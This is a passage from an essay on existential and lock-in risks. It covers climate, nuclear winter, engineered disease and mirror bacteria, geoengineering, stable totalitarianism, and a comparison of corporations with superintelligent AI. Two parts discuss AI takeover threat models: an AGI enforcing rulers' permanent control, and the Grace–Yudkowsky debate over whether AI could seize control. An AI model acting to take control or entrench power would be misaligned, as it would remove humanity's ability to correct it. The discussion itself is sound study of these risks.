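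In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agree that scientists should study catastrophes but object to the assumptions behind the heat map. The heat map's emissions scenario assumes heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy, which they consider implausible. For a more realistic scenario with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming, they cite estimates of climate damage of about 2% to 15% of world GDP in 2100. Even in a pessimistic economic forecast, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then. A country whose income doubled and then lost 15% to climate damage would still be 70% richer than today, although an average like this can hide famine in the poorest regions.

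Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) concede in *Reply to Burgess et al* that such high emissions look unlikely, but argue that the same temperatures could still arrive if the climate responds more strongly than expected or if people go on emitting for longer. The heat map assumes about 2.8 °C of warming by 2070. On present policies the world would reach roughly that level around 2100, so the scenario may be about thirty years early rather than impossible. Kemp and colleagues also distrust the economic models because they have well-known flaws and provide little information about extreme cases.

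To show that moderate warming could also end badly, Kemp and colleagues list five places where things might go wrong: emissions, the climate's response, the effects on people, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the five are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%.

The 99% is only an illustration, and the 5% result assumes that one failure is enough. If all five had to fail, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But the five affect each other, and a catastrophe probably needs several failures but not all of them, so the calculation can't show whether the risk is 5% or far smaller. Even a global catastrophe, which Kemp and colleagues define as the loss of a quarter of the world's people, would leave about six billion alive.

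To cause human extinction, warming would have to make every inhabited region unlivable or destroy farming everywhere. The hottest IPCC scenarios would bring back, by the 22nd century, temperatures last seen about 50 million years ago. Early primates lived through that period, and forests grew in the Arctic. Such heat could be deadly in much of the tropics, and rising seas could flood many of the world's great cities, but there would still be cooler land where people could grow food. However, humans have never had to adapt so fast, and the migration of billions of people between nuclear-armed states could lead to war.

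The evidence that climate change is what Ord calls a risk factor is therefore much better than the evidence that it could end civilisation by itself. Exaggerating the danger can also do harm. Burgess and colleagues point out that frightening forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy.

### Nuclear war and famine

A nuclear war could kill far more people than climate change, and far more quickly. Most of the dead would starve in countries that no bomb had hit. Burning cities send up soot, and if enough of it reaches the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it can block sunlight for years.

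Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the resulting famine in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (2022). They simulated how different amounts of soot would change the weather, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and compared the remaining food with each country's needs. Three of their six scenarios show the range of results.

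| War | Weapons used | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Crops around the world yield about 7% fewer calories over the five years after the smallest war, and about 90% fewer three or four years after the largest.

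To estimate famine deaths, Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, and that within each country some people get just enough to survive while the others get nothing. They include some rationing measures, such as feeding people part of the grain that normally goes to animals. They leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and unusual foods such as seaweed, all of which could save lives. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive fallout and the collapse of governments, so the death toll could be higher or lower than they estimate.

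The amount of soot is the most disputed assumption. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the world for long. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who worked on the famine study, and two colleagues objected that the simulated area held much less fuel than a dense South Asian city. Nobody can settle this by experiment. In 1991, some scientists feared that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells would disrupt the weather across Asia, but the smoke didn't rise high enough.

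*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report requested by Congress, examined each stage from the choice of targets to fires, soot, climate, farming and society, and found large gaps in knowledge at every one. It recommended better models and data instead of endorsing one death toll. The estimate of five billion deaths is too uncertain to treat as a firm forecast, but nuclear winter is still worth taking seriously, because even at the smaller estimates it would be one of the worst disasters in history.

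Xia and colleagues started from the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion, so if the worst figure is right, roughly a billion people would still be alive after two years, about as many as lived in 1800. Australia and New Zealand do comparatively well in the model because their wheat tolerates the cooler weather and they have few people to feed. They are also far from the likely targets, though starving refugees might head there by ship.

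The soot from a nuclear war would clear after about a decade, and survivors would have libraries, tools and millions of tonnes of refined metal in the ruins. Europe's population took around two centuries to recover after the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of its people. The comparison is imperfect because the plague left buildings, fields and governments intact. Survivors of a nuclear war would have lost or used up much of what modern farming needs, and people have already extracted the most accessible coal and oil. These obstacles could delay recovery for centuries, but nobody has shown that they would prevent it permanently. A war fought with more weapons, or followed by a pandemic, would make recovery less likely.

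### Governments are the better test

Decisions about using nuclear weapons can depend on very few people. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts its captain wanted to fire, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

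No company has this power. Private contractors assemble American warheads at a plant in Texas, but they have no say in their use. Governments control the risk, though arms companies can increase it indirectly by lobbying. Northrop Grumman, for example, is building a new American land-based missile and profits when Congress keeps such missiles. An enemy could destroy these missiles on the ground, which puts a president under pressure to launch them quickly.

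Governments are a better test than companies of whether a powerful organisation could destroy humanity, because those of the United States and China command far more money and force than any company. Doubters sometimes point out that companies have existed for centuries without destroying humanity, but this is weak evidence that no organisation could. Governments have built weapons that could kill billions of people, come close to using them by mistake, and ruled whole populations by terror, though none has yet ruled everyone or lasted for ever.

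Government power, rather than good character, may also explain companies' restraint. No major state would let a company own nuclear weapons, and some companies might well acquire them if they could. The East India Company raised an army larger than most kingdoms' when Britain allowed it. Companies' harmless record with weapons of mass destruction is therefore mainly evidence that states protect their monopoly on force, not that companies would be safe owners.

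Leaders threaten mass death to prevent an attack, seldom because they want to destroy the world, and they would usually lose everything if the threat failed. The danger comes from keeping nuclear weapons ready for decades, through crises, technical faults and changes of leader.

### People who want everyone dead

A few people want human extinction. In two papers from 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres asked who would press a button that instantly killed everyone. Most terrorists wouldn't, because they are fighting for a country, a faith or a people they want to survive. Torres found the people most likely to press it among believers who hope to hasten the apocalypse, radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without humans, people who consider death the only sure end to suffering, and people with a personal hatred of mankind. One of the shooters at Columbine High School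 in 1999 wrote in his diary that he wanted to kill everyone.

None of these people had the means. Even a disease, which spreads by itself, takes a long series of steps to create and release, and failure at any step ends the attempt. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled this in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). If there are ten steps, a lone attacker with a 30% chance of success at each would complete them all about six times in a million. A well-funded institution with a 90% chance at each would succeed about 35% of the time, so it would take some 59,000 lone attackers to pose as much danger as one such institution. These numbers are invented, but they show why Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the few powerful actors currently matter more than the many weak ones. Technology that made every step easier could make the many weak actors matter more.

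The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the best-known attempt at mass murder by disease. It had thousands of members, several trained scientists and a large fortune. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried repeatedly to spread germs and toxins in and around Tokyo, but as far as investigators know it killed nobody this way. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it released on five underground trains in March 1995, killing 14 people and injuring thousands.

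Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed jailed members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). The cult's leaders had chosen staff more for loyalty than for skill, and these staff lacked the practical knowledge that scientists usually learn from one another. The cult's strict hierarchy made ambitious projects easy to start but hard to judge honestly. The cult also had to rush its work because it feared the police.

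Aum may not have wanted extinction. Mark Juergensmeyer, a sociologist of religion who interviewed members after the attack, concluded that they expected outsiders to start a nuclear apocalypse and the cult to survive it, rebuild the world and rule Japan. If he is right, the standard example of a group that wanted to kill everyone actually wanted power. Even with resources that few terrorists could match, Aum failed to kill more than a few dozen people.

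### States, laboratories and mirror bacteria

States have had much more success with biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans them, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet leaders blamed bad meat, and the truth came out only after the country collapsed. The programme shows that a government can hide such work for years, but its weapons were meant for use against enemies, not all of humanity.

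Companies can release germs by accident. In 2019 a state-owned company in Lanzhou, China, used out-of-date disinfectant while making an animal vaccine, and live bacteria drifted out of the factory in its waste gas. More than 10,000 people tested positive for brucellosis, which can cause fever and joint pain for months. The disease rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak died out. The same mistake at a factory working with a contagious germ could have much worse results.

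Even a very deadly disease would probably not kill everyone. Some people would have resistance, others live on remote islands, and many would stay at home once they knew of the danger. These are the main reasons to expect survivors from any natural plague, and they apply to most artificial ones too.

Mirror bacteria might be an exception. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that it could escape much of the immune system, which relies partly on the shape of germs' molecules to recognise and destroy them. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It could infect people,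 animals and plants, and spread through soil and water where nobody could remove it.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought it would take at least another decade. Some of its members had been trying to create mirror cells and gave up because of the risk. The group recommended that nobody conduct or fund research aimed at creating them unless new evidence shows that mirror life would be safe. Its argument rests on theory and on experiments with separate mirror molecules. It is still uncertain whether a mirror bacterium would find enough food outside the laboratory and how well the immune system would cope, and testing this directly would require making one.

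A company could easily have a commercial motive for making mirror bacteria. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria might be a cheap way to produce them. A company seeking only profit could therefore cause harm that outlasts both the company and its customers. Scientists raised the alarm before anyone had a product to defend, unlike in the DuPont case. But their warning is only a recommendation, and it will work only if every laboratory capable of making mirror bacteria follows it.

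### Cooling the planet for profit

Volcanic eruptions can cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or two. Solar geoengineering would imitate this by spraying particles from aircraft. It would reduce global warming but leave the carbon dioxide in the air.

It is also surprisingly cheap. Wake Smith, who has studied the aircraft it would need, estimated in 2020 that it would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. Amazon's operating profit in 2025 would have paid for more than four degrees of cooling for a year. No company could buy as much influence over the whole planet by any other lawful means. It would also need a fleet of specially designed aircraft and permission to fly them. When a small American start-up released balloons of sulphur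 dioxide in Mexico in 2022, the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

Stardust, founded in 2023 by researchers who had worked in Israel's nuclear programme, has much larger plans. It is developing its own reflective particle and raised $60 million from private investors in October 2025, bringing its total to about $75 million. Stardust says it would use the particle only for governments and under their rules. But its investors will earn a return only if governments buy, so the company has a financial reason to present the technology as safe and necessary. A government that relied on a patented particle might also find it hard to change supplier.

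The gravest danger is that the spraying stops suddenly. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the spraying had been offsetting a degree of warming, most of that degree would return within a decade or two. The world now warms by a little over 0.2 °C per decade, so plants, animals and farmers would have to adapt several times as fast as they do now. Kemp and colleagues conclude that geoengineering might improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one worse than warming itself.

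Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that such a shock would be fairly easy to prevent. Several countries could keep spare aircraft and materials, and they would have months to restart before much warming returned. A company's bankruptcy would therefore be manageable as long as other people knew how to make its particle. Only a disaster that disabled every capable country for years, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, would lead to the full shock, and the survivors would then face rapid heating as well. A company can't cause the full shock without a separate catastrophe.

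### Which dangers could be existential?

There is no strong evidence that any form of physical damage would lead to an existential outcome. The ranking below starts with the best-supported danger, though the order of the top two is debatable.

| Danger | Evidence for extinction or permanent collapse | Could a company cause it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | A plausible way to reach everyone, through mirror bacteria that don't yet exist | Conceivably, by accident |
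| Nuclear war | Models with billions of deaths, but also with survivors | No |
| Climate change | Good evidence of widespread harm, little of extinction | No |
| Solar geoengineering | A danger mainly after another catastrophe | Only with governments' consent |

If the ranking were by the chance of killing a billion people, nuclear war would come first, because the weapons exist and governments keep them ready. This section ranks mirror bacteria first only because distance and cold-tolerant wheat would offer no protection from them. A reader who doubts that such bacteria could survive in the wild would have reason to rank nuclear war first.

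Companies have done the most harm through dangers that no single company could turn into an existential catastrophe. Fossil fuel companies have helped to warm the whole planet, but they did so with state producers and billions of customers, and people will probably still be able to respond to the result. A biotechnology company could cause an existential catastrophe alone if it created a self-spreading organism that nobody could stop. This is the best physical case for the narrow claim that a company alone could end civilisation, but it depends on a technology that is probably years away.

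## Whether human domination could become permanent without AI

A company or government that could not kill everyone might still ruin humanity's future by ruling forever. Stephen Clare examines this danger in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A totalitarian state demands complete obedience from its whole population and enforces it with surveillance, violence and an official ideology. Clare calls totalitarianism "stable" if it lasts for many thousands of years or forever. He considers AI the most likely way for a regime to last that long, so his risk estimate is mostly about a world with AI.

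### How long is permanent?

The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in under four years, but then the regime fell and the survivors could start again, as the people of Bengal did after the famine of 1770. Survivors would not have that chance under lock-in, the term researchers use for a state of affairs that becomes so entrenched that it lasts indefinitely.

Ord uses a slightly weaker test than "forever". In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he writes that a dystopia must close off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, but it doesn't have to last millions of years or be impossible to escape. A tyranny that lasted until an outside disaster killed everyone would meet this test, but one that ended with those chances intact would be "a dark age in our story", even if it had lasted a thousand years.

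Lasting a thousand years is already very hard for a regime that runs even a small risk of falling. Suppose the risk is 1% a year. Such a regime would last a century on average, which is longer than the Soviet Union did, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

A regime would have to cut its yearly risk of collapse to about 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. A regime that kept getting better at suppressing its opponents would have better odds, so the important question is whether rulers can remove the causes of collapse.

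### What has ended totalitarian regimes

Clare argues that a totalitarian regime could ruin humanity's whole future only if it arose, dominated all or much of the world, and entrenched itself indefinitely.

Many regimes will probably be candidates for permanent domination. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half of the world's countries as autocracies. In a fifth of all countries, citizens can't vote for their leaders or their legislature.

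No regime has come close to dominating the world. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people at its peak, and the Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people. Communist governments ruled about a third of humanity in the mid-1980s, but the two largest, the Soviet Union and China, were rivals that had fought on their border in 1969.

Three forces have kept regimes from entrenching themselves. The first is outside rivals, which destroyed several of the worst regimes. Allied armies ended Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich after twelve years. Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove out the Khmer Rouge in January 1979.

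Internal resistance brought down Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Romania for 24 years. In December 1989 his forces shot protesters in Timișoara, but the protests spread to the capital and the army changed sides. A firing squad executed him on Christmas Day.

Succession is the third force, because a dictator's successors may not want to govern the same way. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, loosened censorship and allowed contested elections, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991.

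North Korea has survived all three forces since 1948. Power has passed twice from father to son, and the government has nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. But the country depends heavily on trade with China, so it isn't a model for a regime that would have to rule the world by itself.

### Luck or a built-in weakness?

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) estimated that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argued that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A regime could therefore become much milder without giving up power, as the Chinese Communist Party did after Mao died in 1976.

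In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether the short lives of these regimes were "inherent or accidental". If they were inherent, totalitarianism hardly threatens humanity's long-term future, but if they were accidental, a future dictator could learn from earlier dictators' mistakes, such as Hitler's decisions to invade the Soviet Union and declare war on the United States within six months of each other.

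Caplan thinks succession is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he argues that heirs tend to be milder because revolutions and secure regimes reward different people. Revolutions bring bloodthirsty risk-takers with sincere beliefs to the top. Once the regime is secure, a party career attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. Caplan counts Gorbachev among the opportunists and says that by the time Gorbachev realised how dangerous his reforms were to his own position, only mass murder could have saved it, and he was too squeamish for that. One of Caplan's readers added that dictators get rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as themselves, so nobody equally brutal is left to succeed them.

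A regime could try to solve this by shielding its future leaders from foreign ideas. But if freer and richer countries exist, it has to learn from them to keep up, and its rising officials then see how much better people live there. A totalitarian world state would not have this problem, because there would be no other country to compare it with or to overtake it. Caplan therefore considers world government the greatest political danger, and any technology that helps with succession the greatest technological one.

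He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years, and then last for at least a thousand more, at 5%. He also estimated how that chance would change in different circumstances:

| If, over the next thousand years... | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| cheap genetic screening arrives and parents remain free to use it as they like | 3% |
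| cheap genetic screening arrives under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| the number of countries falls to one | 25% |

By Caplan's estimates, the risk is 250 times higher with a single world state than with many countries. His estimates also imply that he thinks the world will probably not unite. If a single world state would bring a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of a single world state can't be more than 20%, because 20% × 25% is already 5%.

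A world state could produce its own rivals, although the argument about outside comparison is plausible. After the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, his relatives fought over the succession and the empire split into four. A ruler without foreign enemies would also lose a common excuse for emergency powers, as another of Caplan's readers pointed out. Caplan describes his estimates as guesswork. He wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, but he warned that fear of other catastrophes might persuade countries to unite under a government that later became totalitarian.

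### Why human institutions drift

Caplan's heirs and opportunists illustrate a more general difficulty. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists three reasons people have never been able to control the distant future: they die, they can't precisely determine the next generation's values, and they can't set up institutions that reliably pursue their goals after they are gone.

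Written rules do less to make domination permanent than one might expect, because the people who interpret them change even if a state preserves the text for centuries. In 1896 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Equal Protection Clause allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it ruled that segregated schools violated that clause, though its wording had not changed.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* how AI could remove this difficulty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do almost any mental work people can. Rulers could build an AGI whose goal was to enforce their constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in several places. If one copy became corrupted, comparing it with the others would reveal the error. The rulers could also reload the original from time to time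 to check that later versions still interpreted the rules the same way. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Finnveden and his co-authors say that a feature of society becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was very uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a regime could lock in its power even if its laws, leaders and borders kept changing, as long as the same kind of people stayed in charge in almost every possible future.

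A permanent human regime would therefore need another way to copy its values accurately from one generation to the next, or to stop the generations from changing.

### Surveillance, long life and genetic selection

Better surveillance would help rulers find their opponents. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million people, but could not watch everybody. If each officer worked one of three daily shifts and could watch ten people at once, watching the whole population around the clock would take 4.8 million officers. Computers can do most of this work, but only with automatic recognition and analysis that counts as AI.

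Surveillance is also useless to a regime whose officers won't act on it. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protest movement in Leipzig. When about 70,000 people marched there on 9 October 1989, the authorities had police and soldiers ready but let the marchers pass.

Reliable lie detectors, perhaps using brain scans, could help a regime choose loyal successors. But they can detect only what people believe at the time. Gorbachev seems to have believed that he was saving socialism, so he might have passed the test.

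Longer lives would postpone the problem of succession, and several dictators have shown an interest in extending theirs. Kim Il-sung, North Korea's founder, received blood transfusions from young Koreans and died at 82. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's former president, spent millions on longevity research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*, a microphone at a 2025 parade in Beijing caught Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping that repeated organ transplants might one day make people immortal.

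A dictator who never aged could still lose power. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who fell by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders might become more dangerous to a ruler if they could no longer hope to succeed him when he died. A ruler's own opinions can also change. Deng Xiaoping had been a Communist for half a century before he began to move China towards a market economy. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality alone would keep anyone's values stable.

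Genetic selection is the most serious alternative to AI for making domination permanent, because it would directly shape the next generation's values. In a passage from his chapter reproduced on Econlib, Caplan notes that genes influence political outlook. A cautious regime could test for a tendency to think critically and bar people who had it from the party. A more ambitious one could take complete control of reproduction and raise loyal citizens in state orphanages. Caplan thinks there would soon be almost no chance of a secret sceptic rising to the top.

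Using genetic selection to keep a regime in power would be much harder than Caplan suggests. Twin studies attribute less than half of the differences in political outlook to genes, and the genetic part comes from a huge number of variants with tiny effects. Each generation takes about 25 years, so the regime would have to survive by ordinary means for perhaps a century before it could rely on selection. It would also need clever and ambitious people to run its army and laboratories, and those are the people most able to overthrow it.

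In *Could a permanent global totalitarian state ever be permanent?*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raises a more basic objection, that any population that reproduces will keep evolving, including the elite. A dictator may want their family to rule forever, but bad marriages and the random mixing of genes usually spoil this plan within a few generations. Over thousands of generations, any inherited trait that helped people have more children under the regime would spread, and rulers could not predict what the resulting people would be like.

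As one reply to Miller suggested, a regime that controlled reproduction could interfere with this process, because technology might keep ahead of slow biological change. Evolution would also be too slow to help people living under the regime, since a hundred generations take about 2,500 years. But a breeding programme would need human managers, who would have their own ambitions and disagreements. Miller makes an exception for artificial rulers that neither evolve nor learn.

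### The estimates with and without AI

Clare multiplies three numbers to estimate the risk over roughly the next century. He gives a 25% chance that future technologies, "particularly AI", will make entrenchment technically possible. He gives another 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds:

25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%.

He puts the chance of success so low because he expects fierce resistance from the rest of the world. He is very unsure of all three numbers.

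Removing AI mainly changes the 25% chance that entrenchment becomes possible. Nobody has published an estimate of that chance without AI, so the bottom two rows of the table below use invented numbers to show how much it affects the result.

| | Technology makes it possible | Someone tries | They succeed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare's estimate | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.31% |
| Without AI, same chance of success | 5% | 25% | 5% | 0.06% |
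| Without AI, harder to succeed | 5% | 25% | 1% | 0.01% |

History also gives good reason to lower the chance of success. Clare expects a would-be world ruler to use AI to gain a decisive military advantage, and such advantages have been rare and short. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union built its own in 1949, and it did not conquer the world in that time. Clare also writes that "most — possibly all" of the plausible routes to stable totalitarianism use advanced AI, and if all of them do, the chance without AI is zero.

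Caplan's estimate looks higher. His 5% over a thousand years is about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly, and the technologies he discusses are mainly biological. But he counts any world regime that lasts a thousand years, and many of those would be dark ages by Ord's test. For this reason, an older version of the 80,000 Hours profile put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than 5%. Clare's estimate covers a single century, but over Caplan's thousand years the risk per century might rise, because biologists could learn a great deal about ageing and inheritance even without AI.

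David Althaus, who studies malevolent leaders and fanaticism, thinks Clare underestimates this danger. He was responding to an estimate of about a 1 in 30,000 chance of permanent control of the whole world; Clare's present estimate is roughly 100 times higher. Clare expects other countries to unite against a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replies that autocracies often help each other, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War, and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do to some extent now. He guesses that autocracies produce 20% to 25% of the world's output. If none of them reform and the rest of the world can't or won't remove them, they might keep a similar share of the future. He thinks there may be more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of humanity's future and cause enormous suffering indefinitely.

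Althaus is right that a regime can do terrible permanent harm without ruling everyone. But alliances between dictators are fragile: Hitler invaded the Soviet Union 22 months after signing a pact with Stalin. If a group of autocracies controlled a quarter of the world, their subjects could also still compare their lives with those of people outside, which Caplan thinks weakens such regimes. And Althaus is worried about fanatics who have AGI, which could enforce their beliefs long after they would otherwise have died or changed their minds. His objection justifies raising Clare's estimate, but it gives little reason to expect permanent rule without AI.

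### Could a company rule forever?

Clare's definition of totalitarianism fits companies badly, since few want to control what people think. It might also exclude some kinds of exploitation. A reader of *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum copy of Clare's article, asked about a state that gave millions freedom while mistreating 95% of humanity. A company that ruled the world for its shareholders' benefit would fit that description.

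Companies have an advantage over dictatorships because they have largely solved the problem of succession. A board can replace a chief executive in an afternoon, and the company keeps its property, contracts and debts. The goal of making money also survives these changes better than most ideologies do. It does not depend on successors sharing the founder's beliefs, because shareholders dismiss managers who lose too much money and rivals take over companies that fall behind.

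But this discipline depends on shareholders with legal rights and rivals that can win. No company has come close to controlling the whole world economy. One that controlled it would have no competitors to punish it for neglecting profit, and its managers would control the courts meant to protect its shareholders. The managers could come to care more about status, family or ideology than about dividends, and the company's goals would then drift as those of other governments do.

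Most companies disappear before they can drift for long. If the 50 largest industrial companies kept halving in number every twenty years, as they did after 1980, fewer than two of the original 50 would remain after a century. The Hudson's Bay Company lasted 355 years, but it had a claim to govern for only the first 200. An English king gave it that claim in 1670, along with a trading monopoly over a territory that covered roughly a third of present-day Canada. The company gave up the territory in 1870 and survived as a chain of department stores, which closed in 2025.

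Surveillance or longer lives would do little to free a company from its dependence on courts, customers and staff. If it escaped that dependence by becoming a state, it would face outside rivals and internal resistance as well.

An industry can outlast all its companies and keep exploiting people without anyone in overall control. The Atlantic slave trade lasted for more than 350 years and carried about 12.5 million Africans from their homes. Slavery was thousands of years older, and for most of that time people in many societies took it for granted. Slavery is the best historical evidence that human domination can last without a plan or advanced technology.

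British slave traders had money, ships and friends in Parliament, but they depended on laws that Parliament could change. Enslaved people in Haiti rose up in 1791 and won independence by 1804. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and the navy began to stop slave ships. After a large uprising in Jamaica, Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Slave owners could not prevent this, though they were still powerful enough to obtain £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending.

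## How corporations compare with a superintelligent AI

No company has permanently escaped the governments, rivals and staff it depends on. This is a problem for the argument that AI will escape human control, because much of that argument also seems to apply to companies. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, took the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity and replaced "AI" with "corporation". She concluded in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the argument "proves too much about corporations".

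### One argument, two conclusions

| Premise | Superhuman AI | Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues goals | People will build AI that pursues goals, because such AI is useful | People set up companies to pursue profit, because this pays |
| Its goals are bad | Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly human values, and most other goals would be disastrous if pursued without limit | Nobody knows how to give a company exactly human values either, and profit is not the same as human welfare |
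| It can take control | It could outwit humanity quickly, or gather power gradually | It has far more brainpower than any one person, and it gathers money and influence |

Anyone who accepts all three premises about corporations should conclude that corporations are an existential risk. Someone who denies this, as Grace does, must reject at least one premise for corporations and explain why it still holds for AI. Grace suggests that companies may not have destroyed the world because the people inside them can hold them back, because they aren't clever enough, or because they don't pursue their goals consistently enough. If one of these is the real reason, the argument about AI needs an extra premise that AI will be different, and someone has to show that it is true.

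Ten years earlier, in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) had used the comparison to draw attention to corporations rather than AI. He considered the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small but thought that people had overlooked corporations, the artificial agents they already lived with. He wanted society to define the rights and responsibilities of corporations. Like most writers who make the comparison, he didn't predict that corporations would end humanity.

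The first two premises fit companies only loosely. A company pursues profit, but its managers also want to get promoted, have their weekends free and stay out of prison. Its goals also overlap with other people's enough that many are glad it exists. Grace thinks AI could turn out much the same. She distinguishes a system that always takes the action that best serves one fixed measure from a system that only tends to bring something about. The first kind would have a reason to seize anything useful, including the whole planet. An AI of the second kind that behaved like a good manager at Walmart might never consider doing so. An AI that learned from huge numbers of human examples might also end up with goals about as close to ours as other people's are.

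Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise. In a 2023 Hear This Idea interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace raised the possibility that corporations are taking over the world and destroying humanity, only very slowly, and that AI would speed this up. Because this prediction has no deadline, the record so far can neither refute nor support it. Grace isn't dismissing the danger from AI, since she said in the same interview that she had once put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 19% and might now go higher.

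### Work that many people can share

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, responded to the comparison before Grace wrote. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital's online guide to the dangers of advanced AI, he argues that a company outperforms individuals only at work it can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different teams can work on the wings, the cabin and the controls.

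Some tasks can't be divided effectively among many people. If a company the size of Microsoft had played the world champion at the board game Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, but thousands of colleagues would have added little help, and the champion would have won.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. He won after four months, but he said he had never put so much effort into a game, and he admitted reading the other side's online discussions. The crowd, advised by several strong young players, played far better than its average member could have, but it still lost to one exceptional player, even with a day to think about each move.

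Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simulation to show why large groups improve so slowly at this kind of task. In it, everyone in a group suggests a strategy, and the group picks the best. Suppose one person's ideas score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of them score between 80 and 120. If the ideas are independent, the best one scores as follows.

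| People in the group | Average score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1.5 million, about as many as work for Amazon | 199 |

The first 99 extra people add 50 points, but going from a thousand people to the whole of Amazon adds only 34. Miles quotes lower scores in his video, but they level off in the same way. He agrees that a group of a thousand is superintelligent in a sense, since even its poor ideas are better than almost anything one person thinks of. But he thinks the model overestimates companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one.

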